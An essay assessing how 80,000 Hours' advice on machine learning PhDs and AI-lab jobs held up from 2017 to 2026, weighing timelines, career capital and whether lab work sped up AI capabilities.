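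Some people in the movement thought the guide had been closer to the truth. *The career and the community*, a forum post from March 2019, argued that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital rather than trying to do good immediately. It blamed social pressure for pushing new graduates towards jobs at the movement's own organisations, though its author acknowledged making many unsubstantiated claims.

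The machine learning PhD drew little criticism in this dispute. People who wanted to build career capital could approve of it because it taught rare skills and led to well-paid jobs, and so could people who wanted to enter a priority path directly, since it was the normal way into AI safety research. The argument was mostly about consulting, so nobody had to settle whether five years was too long.

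In the 2023 edition of its guide, 80,000 Hours stopped telling readers that it was a mistake not to get transferable career capital, and told them to concentrate on "getting good at something that's useful".

### A reader who applied in December 2017

Suppose someone read the PhD review when it came out in June 2017, applied to American universities that December and started the following autumn.

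| Academic year | The student | Developments in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Takes classes | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model that can write passable paragraphs |
| 2019–20 | Finishes classes and starts research | OpenAI announces GPT-3, more than 100 times as large |
| 2020–21 | Does research | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 2021–22 | Does research | OpenAI uses people's judgements to train language models to follow instructions |
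| 2022–23 | Finishes, if the degree takes five years | OpenAI releases ChatGPT and then GPT-4 |
| 2023–24 | Finishes, if it takes six | Google and Anthropic release rivals to GPT-4 |

A student in Britain could have finished in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT.

When this student applied, many safety experiments used simulated robots and video games. By the time they graduated, researchers were mostly interested in large language models. A thesis on Atari games might have looked dated, but learning reinforcement learning would still have been worthwhile, because OpenAI's method for training models to follow instructions was essentially the one used earlier to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Students also tend to choose a thesis topic after finishing their classes, which for this student was after GPT-3 came out.

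The drawback was that PhD students were away from the labs building the large models. Universities could not afford to train anything the size of GPT-3, while an engineer who joined a safety team in 2019 could have worked with these models from the start. The student would probably have learned less engineering too. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, called academia "generally a poor place" to learn it, because fellow students are rarely excellent engineers and supervisors have little reason to teach it.

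In return, the student got several years of practice at choosing research questions, perhaps some published papers, and a qualification that employers still wanted. According to Rogers-Smith, DeepMind explicitly required a PhD for research scientists in 2022, but not for research engineers.

The answer also depends on what the student would have done otherwise. The comparison with an engineer at OpenAI applies only if OpenAI would have hired them. OpenAI hired Ziegler after six weeks of study, but its safety team had only a handful of engineers in 2018. For many people who were good enough for a PhD programme, the realistic alternative was an ordinary software job, which would also have kept them out of safety work for years.

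### The advice on PhDs since 2020

80,000 Hours continued to tell readers that the usual first step into technical safety research was a machine learning PhD at a good school. It said that academic centres and DeepMind would probably require one for research posts, which made up a large fraction of the best positions, but that engineers could do without one. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that this advice might be becoming less accurate, and suggested mentioning what people would give up by starting a PhD when powerful AI might arrive fairly soon.

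In a 2022 guide, Charlie Rogers-Smith divided the jobs into research leads, who choose and run projects, and research contributors, who carry them out. A PhD was still the default route to becoming a lead, but people could also start as engineers and gradually take on more research, or do a residency at a company.

A passage in the guide, adapted from the researcher Rohin Shah, mentions ten people without PhDs who were leading research in April 2022 and were clearly worth funding. That was a lot for such a small field, but the passage adds that several of them might do much better work in five years' time if they got a PhD.

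Rogers-Smith also noticed that the distinction between researchers and engineers was disappearing at Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies cared less about a PhD as a signal of ability, and their research depended more on the engineering needed to make models larger. This weakened one of the best arguments from 2017, that research scientists and research engineers needed different training.

80,000 Hours published the longest defence of the degree in 2023, in a new review of technical safety careers. It thought AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, and acknowledged that this was a reason to start work immediately. But it thought finding the right role mattered more than avoiding a delay, because some roles did far more good than others and people varied a lot in which ones suited them.

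80,000 Hours also argued that a PhD was not a "pure delay", because students can do useful research and people in any career spend their first couple of years learning the basics. With a good supervisor and topic, a student's work might be as valuable as anything they would have done elsewhere. If AI began to move faster than expected, students could drop out fairly easily.

This was a good answer for future research leads, who needed practice at running their own projects. It was weaker for everyone else, and the review accepted that engineering jobs were often better preparation for people who wanted to carry out experiments. It also depended on the supervisor, whose quality is hard to judge in advance.

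In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. A six-year degree begun in 2025 would end in 2031. 80,000 Hours suggested that readers consider whether their own plans would produce results soon enough.

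Benjamin Todd went further in a May 2026 80,000 Hours interview, describing how people could move into AI safety work in about three months. They would take a short course, choose a type of work, and ask people in the field how someone with their skills could help. Then they would apply for jobs and fellowships, and use any spare time to make something to show employers. Todd warned that many of the jobs were very competitive, and said that people who got no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

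Todd was talking about operations, communications, policy and law as well as technical research, and a short course doesn't teach anyone to lead a research programme, so his remark doesn't mean that three months of training could replace a five-year degree. It does show how much the field had changed since 2017, when there were few fellowships and hardly any organisations to apply to.

Todd did not tell everyone to hurry, either. He described three possibilities: AI automates AI research within a couple of years, it does so in the early 2030s, or progress reaches a plateau that might last for decades. A new student can do little about the first. Someone with ten years' experience might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate, so Todd thought younger people should generally plan for the slightly slower scenario. That leaves some time for training, though less than there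 was in 2017.

### Does hindsight show that it was a bad bet?

Forecast timelines are now much shorter. In his May 2026 interview, Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI doing AI research by itself by the end of 2028 at 60%. Many of the forecasters whose records most impressed Todd had told him there could be a 10% chance of it in 2026. But 80,000 Hours lengthened its forecast that year, changing "AGI by 2030" on its website to "AGI within the next decade". It had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence for anyone to be sure.

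If AI will be able to do safety research soon, that affects the choice much like a high discount rate. Suppose that human safety research stops being useful once AI can do it, that every year before then counts equally, and that the student does nothing useful during the degree. The sooner AI can do the research, the larger the share of the useful years that a five-year degree takes up.

| AI takes over the research in | Years of work from autumn 2018 | Years left after a five-year PhD | How much more useful the graduate must be |
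|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 32 | 27 | 1.2 times |
| 2040 | 22 | 17 | 1.3 times |
| 2028 | 10 | 5 | 2 times |

If advanced AI arrives in 2028, the five-year degree will have taken up half of the ten years this student had. To make up for that, they would need to be twice as useful afterwards as they would have been without the degree, or 1.5 times as useful if their research as a student was worth half as much as their work in a job.

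In 2017, however, most forecasts pointed to the top row or later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a survey that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2066, when this student would be close to retirement. Becoming 1.2 times as useful is a modest expectation for a PhD.

In 2017, Wiblin told readers that there was perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. Including that chance barely changes the answer. With a 10% chance of 2028 and a 90% chance of 2050, the graduate still has to be only about 1.2 times as useful as someone who skipped the degree. If each year of work counts ten times as much in the early scenario, because the danger is greater and fewer people are prepared, the figure rises to only 1.3. So the arrival of powerful AI sooner than expected doesn't by itself show that the advice was unreasonable.

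A better criticism comes from 80,000 Hours' own method for comparing problems, which assumes that an extra person's impact is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. Todd later estimated that about 30 people were doing technical safety research in 2017, and 80,000 Hours estimated in 2023 that there were around 300. Tenfold growth in six years implies a discount rate of about 47% a year, close to what the leaders said in 2018. Some of this growth was foreseeable, since 80,000 Hours was trying to expand the field and spending on it had already tripled between 2015 and 2017.

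That calculation probably undervalues the PhD. Researchers in 2023 could experiment on capable models, while those in 2018 often had to guess what such models would be like, which was Ord's reason for waiting. Still, the calculation suggests that working early was worth more than 80,000 Hours told people considering the degree.

Todd said that people who acted on the advice to work on AI in 2015 or 2016 are now often "really high up" in nonprofits, safety research teams and governments. But he was talking about people he knew of, and those who tried and failed are much harder to notice. He also didn't separate those who did a PhD from those who went straight into a job.

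Finally, students who accepted a place in 2018 could leave before the five years were up. This student could have left with a master's degree in the summer of 2020, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

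## Could sending people to AI labs have made AI more dangerous?

The advice sent people to companies that were trying to build the technology it warned about. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that most of OpenAI was trying to "push forward AI", while the safety team tried to use those advances to build systems that did what people wanted. A graduate who joined with good intentions might still have sped up the development of powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe.

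The objection makes four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Recruits gave the labs more skilled labour.
2. Some of their safety research also made AI products better, which attracted money for building stronger systems.
3. Some people hired to work on safety later moved to capabilities research.
4. Having them on the staff made a lab look more responsible than it was.

### How much evidence is there?

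The people who joined safety teams probably did little to speed up AI directly, because there were so few of them. OpenAI's safety team had about six people in November 2018, and Ziegler described the tasks it had solved by then as toys.

But 80,000 Hours' 2018 engineering guide also suggested that people who couldn't get a safety job "look for a role in which you can gain relevant experience" and move into safety later. It mentioned that industry labs had research engineering jobs unrelated to safety. Someone who does such a job well is advancing capabilities. To measure the harm, we would need to know how many readers took these jobs and how many later moved into safety, and nobody seems to have counted.

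Olsson took a route like this herself. At OpenAI she worked on Universe, software meant to turn any computer game into a training environment for AI systems. OpenAI hoped that many more games would speed up research, but researchers didn't adopt it. She then built a system for ranking successive versions of a program learning to play the game Dota 2. Both were capabilities projects by most definitions. Afterwards she moved to Google Brain to work on adversarial examples. She said she noticed after arriving at OpenAI how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, which made her want to steer her career towards it.

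Learning from human feedback, the method behind the backflipping robot, is the most important case of safety research that also improved products. By late 2018 about four people on OpenAI's safety team were applying it to language, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) acknowledges that the method has arguably sped up the whole field, because AI that does what people want is more useful and more people build on it. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of this research reduces risk overall.

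The matter can't be settled without good estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the method and how much harder models would be to control without it, and neither exists. Another lab might also have developed the method a little later, since DeepMind had helped with the original research. So the case shows that safety research can speed AI up, but not that this research did more harm than good.

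The only evidence that people drifted from safety to capabilities work is anecdotal. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to apply for other jobs instead. A proper test would be to follow everyone who joined a lab's safety team in, say, 2018 and record what they were doing five years later. The seven OpenAI employees who left to start Anthropic in 2021 would be hard to classify. They left partly because of disagreements about safety, but their company became one of the leading developers of the most capable AI models.

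The credibility claim is plausible but even harder to test, since it requires evidence that investors, officials or job applicants trusted a company because of its safety staff.

80,000 Hours' figures were unlikely to show any of this harm. The organization counted a move to OpenAI as an AI strategy researcher as a success, and it thought it had probably missed many of the career changes that did harm.

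### What 80,000 Hours said about harm in 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours published *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which it has since revised, in June 2017, the same month as its review of machine learning PhDs. The article advises readers not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even if they expect to do more good overall. They are probably overestimating the benefits, and there is often a similar job that does less harm. A harmful job can also damage their character and the reputation of any movement they belong to.

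The article allows some exceptions, but the benefits might have to be about 100 times as large as the harms, or perhaps only two to five times as large if the harm is a side effect. The lower threshold could apply to a safety researcher whose discoveries happen to speed up AI. It applies less clearly to an engineer who works on capabilities to gain useful skills, because that engineer's job is to make AI more powerful.

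The article says that some jobs probably do too much harm, including factory farming, weapons development and marketing cigarettes. It doesn't list work at AI labs. The current version links to an analysis of work at leading labs, but 80,000 Hours didn't publish that until 2023.

On 16 October 2018, 17 days before the podcast with Olsson and Ziegler, 80,000 Hours published Wiblin and Lempel's *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018). In its announcement, *New article* (2018), 80,000 Hours warned that important and neglected problems are "precisely the problems where people can do the most damage" if they are careless. The version now online lists six ways to do harm, such as making a bad mistake through inexperience, hurting a field's reputation, or taking staff and money from better projects, but helping a lab build powerful AI sooner isn't among them. 80,000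 Hours says AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest work it recommends.

80,000 Hours had general principles that readers could have applied to AI labs, but its specific advice about labs was encouraging. In March 2018 Leike told listeners that people worried too much about capabilities research. In November Wiblin asked Olsson and Ziegler whether it was useful for someone who cared about safety to take a capabilities job. Ziegler thought it helped to have more people who cared about safety anywhere in the company, though working directly on safety seemed much more valuable. Olsson said that "simply standing nearby and caring" would achieve nothing in particular. Neither discussed whether the work itself might do harm.

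The guide now includes an undated line near the end, "Working at a leading AI lab might cause harm", with a link to further advice. It appears to refer to the review that 80,000 Hours first published in June 2023, so readers in 2018 almost certainly didn't see the line.

The advice neglected the risk that sending people to AI labs could make AI more dangerous. This risk was easier to overlook in 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2. But OpenAI was already trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a reader on the EA Forum had already asked whether training more machine learning researchers would make AI more dangerous.

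### The case for working at a lab

The best reason to do safety research inside a lab is access to resources. According to 80,000 Hours, employees may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would elsewhere. Security staff can also prevent the theft of a model, which is useful even if the lab that owns it is reckless.

A lab is also one of the best places to learn about AI and meet the people shaping it. This is valuable to people early in their careers, who may do most of their good later. But high pay can make it difficult to leave, and a former employee who still owns shares may find it harder to get a job with a government or an independent evaluator.

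The evidence that safety-minded people can influence a lab's decisions is mixed. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on what safety measures it would take as its models became more capable, which seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. That autumn, however, OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the board was replaced. In spring 2024 several senior members of the company's "superalignment" team resigned, including Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind. They reportedly left because OpenAI hadn't given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

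If a board with the formal power to dismiss the chief executive couldn't make the dismissal last, a junior engineer shouldn't expect to change the company's direction. 80,000 Hours now says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to work there.

A few arguments suggest that speeding up AI might be safer. If researchers slow down while computer chips keep improving, progress could later come in a sudden jump that gives society less time to adapt. An unusually responsible company might also reduce the danger by staying ahead of careless ones. The second argument depends on having good reason to trust a particular company, and the events at OpenAI made that harder.

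### Would someone less careful have taken the job?

A common defence of working at AI labs is that they receive so many applications that somebody else would do the work anyway. That person might care less about safety, so it would be better for a careful person to take the job.

The argument that someone else would have caused the same harms fits badly with the claim that suitable people were scarce, on which 80,000 Hours based much of its case for these careers. When Wiblin asked about replacements in 2018, Ziegler said that both engineers and researchers on OpenAI's safety team seemed "very not replaceable". If a lab can't replace someone, that person is responsible for all the effects of their work, including any part it plays in speeding up AI. An adviser who counts the benefits of that work in full has to count the harms in full too.

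Both claims could still be true of different jobs. According to the 2018 guide, engineering jobs outside safety teams were likely to be more competitive. If so, a lab could probably fill them more easily. Suppose the runner-up for a capabilities job would have done 90% as much work. The person hired then adds only a tenth of a job to the lab's capabilities research, so they add little risk. Their work also does little good, so the case for taking the job depends on what they will learn or how they will affect their colleagues.

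If the runner-up for a lab job joins another lab instead, the total amount of capabilities research goes up by nearly one person's work. This is a bigger problem for an adviser than for one applicant, because persuading many people to study machine learning increases the supply of staff to every lab.

80,000 Hours now thinks the defence that someone else would take the job anyway isn't very strong. If a company offers someone a job, it probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent. And if someone believes a job is harmful overall, there is a strong common-sense case for not doing it, even if someone else would.

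### Eleven expert opinions

Before writing its review of lab jobs, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wanted to reduce the risks from AI should take a job that might advance its capabilities. Its *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 replies in full. About four opposed such work by default, five were fairly open to it, and two said it depended heavily on the details.

One of the strongest opponents wrote that companies were racing ahead with no plan to prevent AI from destroying the world. This expert thought it unacceptable to publish advances in capabilities or to make AI companies look like good investments, and advised people to work only where the research would stay secret. Another opponent argued that a talented person who chose safety over capabilities helped both by advancing safety and by not hastening the danger.

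On the other side, one expert thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up capabilities, because a single engineer usually made little difference. Another noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase that total by about a six-thousandth.

By comparison, one extra person in a safety field of 100 to 300, the range of estimates for 2022, would increase it by 0.3% to 1%, which is 20 to 60 times the percentage increase from adding one person to 6,000. The figure of 6,000 is probably too high, though, because much of the research at NeurIPS has little to do with building the most powerful models. If only 600 people were doing relevant work, the increase in the safety field would be only two to six times as large. The comparison also assumes that an equal percentage increase in both kinds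 of research would leave the risk unchanged, and nobody knows whether it would.

The expert who gave the figure said the argument didn't apply to large labs or funders. It also applies less well to a careers organisation than to a single reader. If 80,000 Hours had sent 30 people into capabilities research, they would have made up 0.5% of the 6,000 but 5% of the 600.

Several experts distinguished between kinds of work. One thought some safety research was worth doing even though it was closely tied to capabilities, and gave the example of amplification, the method Ziegler had helped to test. Another was most concerned about publicly releasing ways to train large models more efficiently, but thought that making an existing model follow instructions could reduce the danger, because it made the model more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world. This second expert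 told students not to worry, since few student projects end up mattering much. That is some reassurance about the PhD advice, at least for the years people spent at university.

Two experts who weren't opposed to capabilities work warned that working at a lab could change people's minds about the risks. One said that people at capabilities labs tended to believe alignment would be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly due to wishful thinking and social pressure. The other could imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and eventually deciding that the risks were overblown without hearing a good argument for that view. This expert generally supported taking a capabilities job to gain skills, but only if the person kept up with safety research and stayed friends with people who worried about the risks.

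The reasons given in the replies are useful, but the replies aren't a representative poll, because 80,000 Hours chose people it already respected and half of them didn't reply.

### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that effective altruist organisations should stop helping OpenAI recruit. OpenAI had broken its promise to the superalignment team. It had also pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or even revealing that the agreements existed. Several former employees thought its safety culture wasn't on course to handle very powerful AI.

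Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need a clear plan and an unusual ability to hold on to their own judgement. A job board couldn't select for that. Raemon also accused the company of safetywashing, or presenting ordinary product work as safety research, and thought people who took such jobs could come away with a distorted idea of safety research.

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied the same day. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he said a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer, and that the board existed to help people find work on important problems. After the news about OpenAI, staff had restricted the company's listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that even a reckless company's models shouldn't leak to its competitors,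 and that the world was better off with talented people doing safety research there, even if the company gave them little power.

Raemon mostly set aside the point about security jobs and asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job. One advert for an alignment researcher described writing efficient code, running experiments and pushing the limits of language models. Raemon put the chance that it was really a capabilities job at 60%. Barnes said he looked at the team as a whole. He would reconsider listing a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goals became less focused on safety. He didn't expect the current team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Raemon thought this was too trusting, given the company's record.

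Barnes was right that an untrustworthy employer can still offer a job worth doing, and security is the clearest example. Raemon had the better argument about the alignment jobs. A year is a long time to wait for evidence, and someone could spend that whole year improving a product. Readers who trust 80,000 Hours may take a listing as a recommendation, whatever the board's FAQ says. Barnes acknowledged that implied endorsement could be a problem and that he had neglected to update the general warning shown with OpenAI's jobs.

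### How the advice has changed since 2023

80,000 Hours was already rewriting its review of lab jobs when the dispute began. That August, it explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024) that events over the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies.

In the summary of the earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risks, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages. The new summary refers to "some roles", leaves out that advantage, and gives the recommendation as "it's complicated".

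The version online in March 2026 keeps that verdict. 80,000 Hours recommends that suitable people consider jobs in safety research, security, some kinds of governance, and policy on how a company releases its models. It advises against most other roles, including sales, fundraising and engineering to make models more powerful, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It also advises anyone who joins to keep friends outside the company and be financially prepared to leave. The review lists alternatives that barely existed in 2018, such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities.

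One of the sources it recommends is Holden Karnofsky's piece on how AI companies can reduce risks. A footnote discloses that he co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some critics still find this far too permissive. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against joining any leading lab, even to work on safety. It says that no lab has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. Employees who made an important safety discovery might also be legally unable to take it elsewhere.

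80,000 Hours remains wary of taking a harmful job to build skills for later, though it doesn't say it's never justified. It urges people to look hard for another way to learn. That rules out many of the jobs that the 2018 engineering guide suggested as stepping stones, but the guide still includes the suggestion, a few lines above the warning.
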